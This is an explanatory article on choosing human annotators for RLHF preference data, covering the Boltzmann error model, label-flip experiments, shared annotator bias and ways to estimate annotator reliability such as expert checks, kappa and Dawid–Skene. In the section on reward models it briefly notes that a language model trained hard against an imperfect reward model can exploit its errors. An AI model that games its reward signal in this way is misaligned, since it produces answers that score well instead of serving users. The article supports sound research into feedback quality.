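# Active annotator selection: choosing which human labellers to use for preference data

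## What does it mean to choose annotators actively?

Active annotator selection means choosing, for each comparison, which person should judge an AI system's outputs. It refines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. In RLHF, a developer pays people, called annotators (or "teachers" in several papers on the subject), to compare pairs of answers, and then trains the system on their verdicts. Annotators differ in what they know, how carefully they read and how much they cost. Active selection aims to send each comparison to the person whose answer is worth the most.

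Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can safely take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot drafts two answers. One warns that ibuprofen can make some of these drugs less effective and suggests asking a pharmacist. The other is longer, reads smoothly and tells the user not to worry. The pair could be judged by a doctor, a careful layperson who looks things up, or a hurried worker paid per comparison. The doctor is the most likely to judge correctly but is also the most expensive. A developer with ten thousand such pairs and money for a few hundred hours of a doctor's time has to decide which annotator should judge each pair.

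### From comparisons to a reward model

Before collecting any comparisons, the developer has a language model that can continue text and has usually trained it further on answers written by people. Written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or caution, nobody can write down the single correct one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developer collects preference comparisons, in which people judge which of two outputs is better.

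A reward model turns those judgements into scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons, where the penalty for each one is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If both answers get the same score, the penalty is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula also doesn't include who the annotator was, so the hurried worker's vote on the ibuprofen pair moves the scores exactly as far as the doctor's would.

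*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system of this kind. The team hired about 40 contractors and built a reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and every pair within a ranking counted as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers supplied 36 comparisons.

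The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a language model trained hard against an imperfect reward model can exploit its errors. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It makes the same assumption about how preferences arise, so it is just as exposed to bad labels. With either method, if enough hurried workers preferred the smooth but wrong answer about ibuprofen, training would produce more smooth but wrong answers, including to questions no annotator saw.

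### The Boltzmann model

To reason about who should judge what, researchers need a model of how people make mistakes. Nearly all of them use the same one. Write Δ for the reward gap, the difference in true reward between the two outputs. Under the Boltzmann model, an annotator prefers the better output with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The number β is the annotator's rationality parameter, and it sets how sharply the choices follow the gap. At β = 0 the annotator is tossing a coin. At a very large β the annotator almost never errs. Giving the three people in the example a β of 4, 1 and 0.5 (invented values, for illustration), the formula yields these chances of picking the better answer:

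| Annotator | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, β = 4 | 73% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Careful layperson, β = 1 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| Hurried worker, β = 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 82% |

At a gap of 1, the doctor is right 98% of the time, the layperson 73% and the hurried worker 62%. But the gap matters as much as the person, because the formula contains only the product of the two. At a gap of 0.25, the doctor is no more accurate than the layperson at a gap of 1. On a pair with a gap of 8, such as one where one of the answers is gibberish, the hurried worker would reach the doctor's 98%.

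This dependence on the gap is the model's main attraction. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) concede in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that the model misses much about human decisions, but they credit its success to people making more errors on close comparisons. Because the model multiplies β by the gap, doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the scale of either. Researchers set β to 1 when there is only one annotator, but when there are several, the ratios between their β values measure their relative reliability.

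The model also omits some things that matter for choosing annotators. With β at zero or above, it assumes that nobody does worse than a coin toss. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from 2026, lists a preference for longer answers and a preference for fluent wrong ones among the common sources of error, and offers expert labels as one remedy for the second. A worker with both habits would choose the wrong ibuprofen answer most of the time, and asking ten more workers with the same habits would only make the mistake look certain. A single β per person also ignores subject matter, though the doctor may be excellent on drug interactions and ordinary on tax law. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) instead treats each label as a measurement of the reward a person would assign after weighing all the relevant information, limited by the attention the person actually paid. That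 seems a better description of the hurried worker, who might judge quite well with another five minutes.

### The assumption of a single annotator

The training penalty described above contains no β, which amounts to assuming that every label comes from one person with a fixed level of noise. Liu and colleagues call this homogeneous feedback. Freedman and colleagues write that almost all deployed systems still rely on this assumption, although developers gather the labels from large and varied groups.

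A mix of good and bad annotators does not behave like one mediocre annotator. Suppose the doctor and the hurried worker each judge half the comparisons. Their pooled answers favour the better output 80% of the time on pairs with a gap of 1, and 91% of the time on pairs with a gap of 3. A reward model fitted as though one annotator with β = 1 had given all these answers would estimate the two gaps as 1.4 and 2.3. The larger gap is three times the smaller, but the reward model makes it only 1.6 times as large. Changing β would not fix this, because it scales both gaps by the same factor. Freedman and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Shirali and colleagues with the general result that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different ones.

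Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagree 23% to 37% of the time. They compiled this range from three RLHF papers published between 2020 and 2022, so it is weak evidence about annotation today. The low end comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, give or take 2 points. The high end comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers found average agreement of about 63% between themselves and their crowdworkers. The InstructGPT paper falls in between, but it fits the range only loosely because the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues report is agreement among their own labellers.

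These numbers are easy to misread as error rates. In the summarization work, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the same kind of comparison, which is if anything less often than the labellers agreed with them. Some pairs are hard to judge, and agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Each person's error rate can also be lower than the disagreement rate, because either person can be the one who is wrong. If two people err independently and equally often, they agree 73% of the time when each is right about 84% of the time.

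That calculation assumes there is a right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies this as a hidden premise of the whole pipeline, in which combining annotators' conflicting answers is supposed to recover the true signal. The premise may fail where people disagree about values. Methods for choosing annotators mostly ignore this case by assuming that everyone is judging the same underlying reward, some more accurately than others.

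In the 2020 paper, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison, to get through more of them. When a comparison gets only one label, the result depends entirely on which labeller happens to receive it.

### Four decisions

Developers make four separate choices about human judgement, and papers with similar titles often address different ones.

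One decision is whom to hire. This sets how many people are in the pool, what qualifications they have, and whether they should resemble the wider population. Coyne calls this choice "annotator selection", but it differs from the selection discussed here. Hiring happens once or a few times in a project, before anyone knows which comparisons will be difficult. It also limits later choices, because a developer who has hired only hurried workers cannot send the ibuprofen question to a doctor.

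Another is which pair to ask about, usually called query selection, which has received most of the attention. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. For each prompt, 30 language models draft answers, a set of small neural networks estimates each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the system picks two answers to compare. Its best methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The paper reports using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data to match or beat fixed ways of picking pairs. A large language model gives all the labels, so the system doesn't choose whom to ask.

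Annotator selection, strictly speaking, means choosing whom to ask about a given pair. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) isolate this choice in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. They draw the pairs at random, and their algorithm chooses only the person, by value of information (roughly, whose answer should improve the reward estimate most). They assume each annotator's β is known in advance, which is rarely true in practice. The choices of pair and person also interact. In the table above, the hurried worker is nearly useless on close calls but respectable on lopsided ones, so a developer who sends only close calls for labelling needs the doctor more. Liu and colleagues therefore search over combinations of pair and annotator, choosing both together at every step.

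The remaining decision is how much to trust a label once it has arrived. Suppose five people judge the ibuprofen pair and split three to two. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) criticize common training methods for treating that result exactly like a unanimous one. Their alternative, a form of label weighting, estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives a comparison more influence when the reliable ones agree on it. Label weighting needs no new labels and works on existing datasets, but it cannot add opinions that nobody collected. If no doctor saw the pair, weighting can at most reduce the influence of the people who did.

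Choosing a pair to compare and choosing an annotator both require a way to measure, in advance, how useful an answer will be. The usual measure is Fisher information, which is how much one answer should narrow, on average, the estimate of an unknown quantity such as the reward gap. Information from independent answers adds up, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the total.

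For an annotator with β = 1, the information one answer gives about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better output. At a gap of 1, this is about 0.20, so a hundred independent answers would estimate the gap with a standard error of roughly 0.23. At a gap of 4, the annotator is right 98% of the time, but each answer gives only about an eleventh as much information because the developer could have guessed it.

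### Where the subject came from

Researchers studied labels from people of unknown skill long before RLHF. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together. Crowdsourcing research later took up the same approach when it became cheap to buy labels from strangers online, typically for sorting items into categories. In reward learning, the target is instead a hidden quantity, and the chance of a mistake depends on how close the two outputs being compared are in that quantity.

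Work on choosing annotators for reward learning began in 2022, with a paper by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that used the simple rule of asking whoever has the highest β. A year later, Barnett and colleagues replaced this rule with the value-of-information calculation. Freedman and colleagues then added prices for querying annotators, and let the system act on what it had already learned instead of asking anyone.

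Developers have been slow to adopt active annotator selection. According to Freedman and colleagues, most deployed systems still collect a fixed batch of comparisons, fit a reward model to it and train on the result, so an algorithm has no chance to pick the next annotator. Research on query selection has also often considered only one annotator. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use a simulated annotator who always prefers the output with the higher reward. The paper also tests crowdsourced labels, but cautions that these may mix several patterns of preference that its algorithms struggle to capture, and leaves multiple annotators to future work.

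## How much does annotator quality change the reward model?

The effect of labelling mistakes on a reward model depends on where they occur. A tired annotator makes mistakes on any kind of pair, and these random mistakes make the reward model's scores noisier and each label less useful. An annotator who knows no medicine mislabels a question about ibuprofen but does fine on other subjects, and mistakes concentrated in one subject lead the reward model to undervalue that subject. If all the annotators in a pool share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the reward model learns that bias.

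### Random errors

The Boltzmann model already allows for mistakes on close calls. Suppose that on top of those, annotators reverse a share ε of their labels by accident, whatever the pair. If P is the rate at which they would prefer the better answer without these flips, the rate in the data is

ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

The formula adds the two sources of labels for the better answer, which are unflipped votes for it, (1 − ε)P, and flipped votes for the other answer, ε(1 − P). *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an inattentive annotator who either judges a pair carefully or tosses a coin. Half the tosses pick the answer the annotator would have chosen anyway, so tossing a coin on 40% of pairs produces the same data as flipping 20% of labels.

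If annotators flip 20% of their labels, a true 90% preference appears as 74%. A reward model converts an observed preference rate p into a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so it learns a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Collecting more labels with the same flip rate makes the estimate of 1.05 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 2.20.

| Share of labels flipped | Observed rate when the true rate is 90% | Learned reward gap | Labels needed on a close pair, relative to no flips |
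|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

The last column is calculated from Fisher information. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, flips multiply the effect of a small change in the reward gap on the observed rate by (1 − 2ε). Information depends on the square of that effect, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)². At 30% flips this factor is 0.16, and the developer needs about six times as many labels for the same precision. One label from someone with 10% flips provides as much information as four from someone with 30%. The loss is greater for lopsided pairs. Where the true preference is 90%, 30% flips raise the number of labels needed almost sixteenfold. All these figures assume that the developer knows ε and corrects for it.

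Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch their mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to compare chatbot answers and justify their choices, but in 200 cases secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The crowdworkers objected in only 9% of those cases, and many wrote a fluent defence of the answer they had just rejected.

Randomly flipped labels can reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers even if the better answer still wins most of the time in each comparison. This can happen when the model has to add up qualities it learned about separately, because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 20% of labels are flipped, a gap of 0.5 shrinks by about 40% and a gap of 4 by two-thirds. Suppose one quality is worth 4 points and two lesser ones are worth 1.5 each. An answer with the major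 quality should beat an answer with both lesser ones by 4 to 3. But if the annotators' comparisons tested one quality at a time, and 20% of the labels for each were flipped, the reward model would wrongly prefer the second answer by 1.6 to 1.3.

### Errors in one subject

Errors that cluster in one subject do this kind of damage much more easily. Suppose people who could check the facts would choose the correct answer 90% of the time when two answers differ only in correctness, and the more stylish answer 90% of the time when they differ only in style. Correctness and style are then worth 2.20 points each, so a stylish wrong answer should tie with a plain correct one.

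If the annotators flip 20% of the correctness comparisons because they can't check the facts, but none of the style comparisons, the reward model gives 1.05 points for correctness and 2.20 for style. It scores the stylish wrong answer 1.15 points above the plain correct one and predicts that people would choose the wrong answer 76% of the time.

The result would be the same even if correctness mattered far more than style. With 20% flips, the observed preference for correct answers cannot exceed 80%, however strongly people prefer them, and that corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Style is still worth 2.20, so the stylish wrong answer scores higher. This problem is hard to see in the overall error rate. If half the comparisons are about style, only 10% of all labels are flips, which looks like good data by the field's standards.

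This is the main reason to care who judges what. Replacing a few hundred crowd labels on correctness with a doctor's would directly address the fault, but doing the same for style would change almost nothing here.

### Shared bias

When annotators' errors are independent, a developer can also get more accurate labels by asking several people about each pair and taking the majority answer, because different people make mistakes on different pairs. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of five about 6%.

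Majority voting fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer when it is worse. The majority of five then chooses it 68% of the time, and the majority of eleven 75%. An annotator's error has a personal part and a part shared with the other annotators. Averaging over n annotators divides the variance of the personal part by n but doesn't reduce the shared part.

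Disagreement between annotators does not look much like independent random errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most of it came from sources such as unclear tasks and response style. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets of human ratings and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. Mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. That shift is hard to explain if careless errors cancel out, though some of it may have other causes, since removing annotators shrinks the pool and may also remove particular values along with the errors.

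### What pooling does

In the earlier example, pooling the doctor's labels with the hurried worker's distorted the learned gaps, even though both were judging the same reward. With three answers, the pooled labels also become inconsistent with one another. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the pooled labels, A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate. Each rate implies a gap of 1.40, as before, so A should score 2.80 above C. But A beats C only 87% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.86, so no three scores fit all three rates. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best compromise places neighbouring answers 1.15 apart. The reward model then predicts 76% instead of 80% for neighbouring answers, and 91% instead of 87% for A over C.

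*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Boltzmann annotator cannot always represent a mixture of Boltzmann annotators. The proof uses a loop of three comparisons. For a single Boltzmann annotator, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of the three opposite choices. In the example above, the two products are about 0.087 and 0.034, so no single Boltzmann annotator could produce those preferences.

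Freedman and colleagues cite this proposition as though it held for every mixture, but it shows only that some mixtures don't fit. If answers came in just two grades, right and wrong, there would be only one gap to learn, and one number would describe the pooled votes exactly. The problem appears with three or more grades, which is normal for chatbot answers.

The effect on the final ranking depends on how the developer assigns the work. Shirali and colleagues also show that, with plenty of data, DPO ranks an answer by how often a randomly drawn annotator would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If annotators share the same values and anyone may judge any pair, that ranking matches the true one, and pooling distorts only the sizes of the gaps. If the work is divided by subject, the two rankings can differ. Suppose the doctor judges all the comparisons about correctness and the hurried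 worker judges all those about style, with a true gap of 1 in each. A reward model that ignores who gave each label learns a gap of 4 for correctness and 0.5 for style. Assigning pairs to the annotators best suited to judge them can therefore introduce a new error unless the training also accounts for each annotator's reliability.

To tell types of annotator apart, a developer has to record who gave each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* restates a proof that a finite dataset of pairwise choices alone is not enough to identify the types of annotator who made them. Identifying the types would take rankings of three or more answers, like those the InstructGPT contractors produced.

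### Experiments that flip labels

Researchers usually test the effect of bad labels by introducing them deliberately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (2026)* describes the standard protocol, in which researchers select a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected answers in each.

Wu tested label flips on HH-RLHF, the dialogue comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant, by training two reward models on 160,800 pairs. One had 86 million parameters (DeBERTa-v3-base) and the other 2 billion (Gemma-2-2B). With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy on 8,552 held-out pairs dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% until flips passed 30%. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% flips in the smaller model and at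 33% in the larger. These results roughly match the flip formula, which predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and about 19% for pairs with a 90% preference, though the two models differ by a factor of two.

Although accuracy stayed steady, many of the reward model's rankings changed. With 10% of the labels flipped, it ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from matching the human label to contradicting it, and 5% the other way. With 30% flipped, the model ranked 20% of the pairs differently. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The flips were unrelated to length, so random errors can make a reward model depend more on a superficial quality.

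*Beyond Binary Preferences (2026)* reports a similarly gentle decline on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, to 75.7% when half were replaced, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all were. A random label is often correct by luck, so replacing 50% of the labels does about as much damage as reversing 25%.

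Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, evaluated both a reward model and policies, on different tasks. They trained the reward model on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. For the policies, they trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, 20,000 from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The figures below are for the ordinary training penalty.

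| | 0% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, digits | 89.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Policy win rate, HH-RLHF | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Policy win rate, UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |

Accuracy on digits falls sharply, while the language models lose about five points. Part of the fall comes from the training method, since a penalty that limits the influence of any single label kept accuracy at 82.2% with 30% of labels flipped. The language models' small losses are hard to interpret because the models were compared with a fixed reference answer, not with the model before preference training. Five points could therefore be a small or large part of what preference training had added.

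The decline steepens at higher noise. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models (2024)*, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Together with the newer results, this suggests that performance falls slowly over a wide range of noise, then sharply near the point where labels carry no information.

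It is uncertain how close real datasets are to the noise level at which reward model performance drops sharply. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference (2026)* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. *RLTHF (2025)*, which describes a method for directing human effort to the hardest pairs, reports that a model's judgments disagreed with 25% of the HH-RLHF labels. Neither figure is a measured human error rate, and the two are far apart. In these experiments, "0% flips" means that no flips were added to any noise already in the dataset.

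Real mistakes also cluster in ways the standard protocol leaves out. *When Human Preferences Flip (2025)* argues that the chance of a flip depends on the content and on how the two answers relate. Nishimori and colleagues concede this about their own theory, noting that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than distinct ones. Wu tested one version of this by reversing a targeted 30% of the labels. Reversing the most clear-cut pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it, and the smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently. The 2024 paper, by contrast, had found that three different types of noise did about the same harm. Wu's test is harsher than real annotation because it reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a person guessing on close calls would get about half of them right. Still, it shows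 that an average error rate is not enough to predict the damage.

### When accuracy and policy quality come apart

Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but these experiments give several reasons to distrust that measure. One is that the test labels contain errors too. If 30% of them are wrong, then by the flip formula, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% shows up as a fall from 66% to 62%. The digit experiment used test labels that were all correct, which may be partly why its decline looks so much worse.

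Accuracy also ignores the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which is sometimes acceptable. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is good enough to improve a policy over its starting point, whatever the sizes of the gaps. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy moves in the right direction but less far. When errors concentrate in one subject, though, the gaps shrink unevenly, and the policy moves towards style and away from correctness. A test set with the same errors as the training set will not reveal this.

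Wu tested the effect of flipped labels using best-of-N selection, in which a language model drafts N answers and the reward model picks one. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models trained on flipped labels chose among them. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The gain from selection shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the judge was a reward model rather than people, the result shows how far the corrupted models drift from that model and is weaker evidence of what users would notice.

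Such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback was found only when somebody inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. Statistical tests can detect errors even when only 10% of the labels are flipped, but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers seldom have either.

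### Expert labels against crowd labels

Flipping labels at random is a substitute for the comparison that matters to anyone choosing annotators, which is to have experts and crowdworkers label the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, and measure which model is better and by how much. No published study appears to have done this for language models.

The MultiPref dataset could be used to test how much annotator quality changes the reward model. *ResponseRank (2025)*, a paper on learning how strong preferences are, describes it as 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, out of a pool of 227 annotators. A researcher could train one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowdworker labels, keeping the prompts, answers and number of labels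 the same. MultiPref's official labels are a majority vote over all four annotations, so each model would be graded partly on labels from the same group that supplied its training data. A fair test would need a third set of judges or questions with checkable answers.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat (2025)* claims that existing reward models outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If true, this would be a strong reason to use experts, but the paper takes the claim from earlier work and does not test it by comparing training on expert and non-expert labels.

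The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between human labels and the same labels altered by a model. *RLTHF* reversed the human labels that differed from its model's, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and trained a policy with DPO on each version. On both datasets, the policy trained on the altered labels improved more over the starting model. Since the pairs were identical, the labels must account for the difference, and the model's changes apparently fixed more mistakes than they introduced. But the reversals also made the labels more consistent, which may make them easier to learn with DPO even where they are wrong.

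## How can reliability be measured without an answer key?

A developer has to find out how good each annotator is before sending each comparison to the person best placed to judge it. Most preference comparisons have no known correct answer, so the developer can't just mark the annotators' work. The developer can instead compare an annotator's answers with agreed answers to a few test items, an expert's answers, other annotators' answers, or the annotator's own answers on another occasion, but each method misses a different kind of bad annotator.

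### Test items

Test items, or "golden questions", are pairs with agreed answers that a developer hides among the ordinary ones. An annotator who scores near 50% on them is guessing or not reading. Distinguishing between annotators with similar accuracy takes many items, because someone who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 64% and 96% on a test of 25 items, and between 72% and 88% on a test of 100.

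Pairs with agreed answers also tend to be easy. The hurried worker from the earlier example is right 98% of the time on a pair with a gap of 8, so the pair hardly helps to distinguish this worker from the doctor. Under the Boltzmann model, one answer gives information Δ²p(1 − p) about β, where p is the chance of a correct answer. For a given annotator, this peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, where the annotator is right 92% of the time. The ideal gap is therefore 0.6 for the doctor and 4.8 for the hurried worker. At a gap of 0.6, the hurried worker's answer gives only a twentieth as much information about their β as it would at 4.8. Even at the ideal gap, an estimate of β from a hundred answers has a standard error of about 15% of β.

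To separate good annotators from very good ones, a developer needs hard items, and the people writing the answer key would often disagree about those. Easy items aren't a substitute, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently still gave inconsistent ratings elsewhere. Test items also measure reliability only on the subjects they cover. And if the people who wrote the key are biased toward longer answers, annotators with the same bias will score well.

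### Agreement with an expert

Instead of preparing a key, a developer can have an expert check a sample of each annotator's finished work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual method in industry and calculate how well it can work. Let η be the share of pairs that an annotator judges with care instead of tossing a coin, p the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and p_e the chance that the expert does. The annotator and the expert then agree with probability

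½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

If a careful annotator and the expert each choose the better answer in 90% of pairs, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert on 82% of pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees on 76%. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the expert would have to check about 440 pairs. If the answers are closer in quality, so that a careful annotator and the expert each choose the better one only 60% of the time, the agreement rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and the expert would have to check about 170,000 pairs.

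Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for real data. They estimated how clear-cut each pair was in four preference datasets, using reward models or the datasets' own preference rates, and calculated the smallest error any checking procedure could achieve. Three of the datasets required 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its pairs have an obvious winner. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the checker knows the true preference rates. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, weekly checks would mean re-judging a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the annotation instead, but would then need a way to assess them.

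Expert checks detect ignorance as well as carelessness, provided the expert knows the subject. But low agreement can have other causes. The formula multiplies the annotator's care by how clear-cut the pairs are, so a careful annotator given unclear pairs can have the same agreement rate as a careless one given clear pairs. The developer has to know how clear the pairs are before using agreement to measure the annotator. An annotator who carefully disagrees with the expert will also look careless, even if the disagreement is about values.

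### Agreement with other annotators

Other annotators are cheaper than experts and can serve as a comparison if several people label the same pairs. The usual statistics correct for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is the rate that two people would reach by chance, given how often each chooses each option. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups with missing labels. If annotators choose the first and second answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers in the 2020 summarization work then gives a kappa of 0.46, and the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers gives 0.26. If two annotators both choose the first answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and an observed 73% gives a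 kappa of only 0.16.

Kappa describes a pair of annotators, and alpha a group, so a low value doesn't show which person is at fault. With three annotators it becomes possible to find out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all label the same twenty pairs:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Cara | 4 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Ana | 2 |

Ana agrees with Ben on 14 pairs (70%) and with Cara on 14 (70%), while Ben and Cara agree on 12 (60%). If the three err independently, these rates are enough to estimate each person's accuracy without any correct answers. Let s be twice a person's accuracy minus one, so that s is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfection. Twice the agreement rate between two people, minus one, then equals the product of their s values. Those products are 0.4 for Ana and Ben, 0.4 for Ana and Cara, and 0.2 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the two products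 that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives s² = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8 for Ana, which is an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 72% each for Ben and Cara.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The Dawid–Skene method does the same job for any number of annotators, even if each of them labels only some of the pairs. It also allows for lopsided errors, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. For each annotator it estimates a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label given each possible truth. The steps are:

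1. Guess the true label of every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Treating the guesses as true, estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each true label is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every pair. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by each annotator's probability of answering as they did if it were true.
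4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, counting each pair fractionally according to its probabilities.

For the twenty pairs above, suppose that in each row of the table the majority prefers the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half. In round one, the guess is the majority's answer. Ana matches it on 18 of the 20 pairs, and her confusion matrix is:

| | Ana chooses first | Ana chooses second |
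|---|---|---|
| First is better (guessed) | 90% | 10% |
| Second is better (guessed) | 10% | 90% |

Ben and Cara match the majority on 16 pairs each, so their matrices have 80% and 20% where Ana's has 90% and 10%. Ana disagrees with both of them on two pairs. If Ben and Cara are right about such a pair, the chance of these three votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. If Ana is right, it is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. The majority's answer therefore has a 64% probability of being right. By the same calculation, the probability is 90% where Ben or Cara disagrees with the other two, and over 99% where all three agree.

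Round two starts from these probabilities. Ana's expected number of correct answers is 10 × 0.993 + 8 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.36, or 17.9 out of 20, so her estimated accuracy is 89%. Ben and Cara fall to 76% because they lose credit for the pairs on which they outvoted her. With these accuracies, the majority's probability of being right on the two disputed pairs drops from 64% to 55%, and it falls below half in the fourth round. The method eventually converges to 95% for Ana and 72% for the others, the same estimates as the agreement formula gave. It then gives a 72% chance that Ana was right on the two pairs where she was outvoted.

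Twenty pairs are far too few to trust this result. If Ben had changed one of his four dissenting votes, the agreement formula would give 91% for Ana, 81% for Ben and 74% for Cara, and the two-person majority would win the disputed pairs again. Ana's score would drop even though her answers stayed the same.

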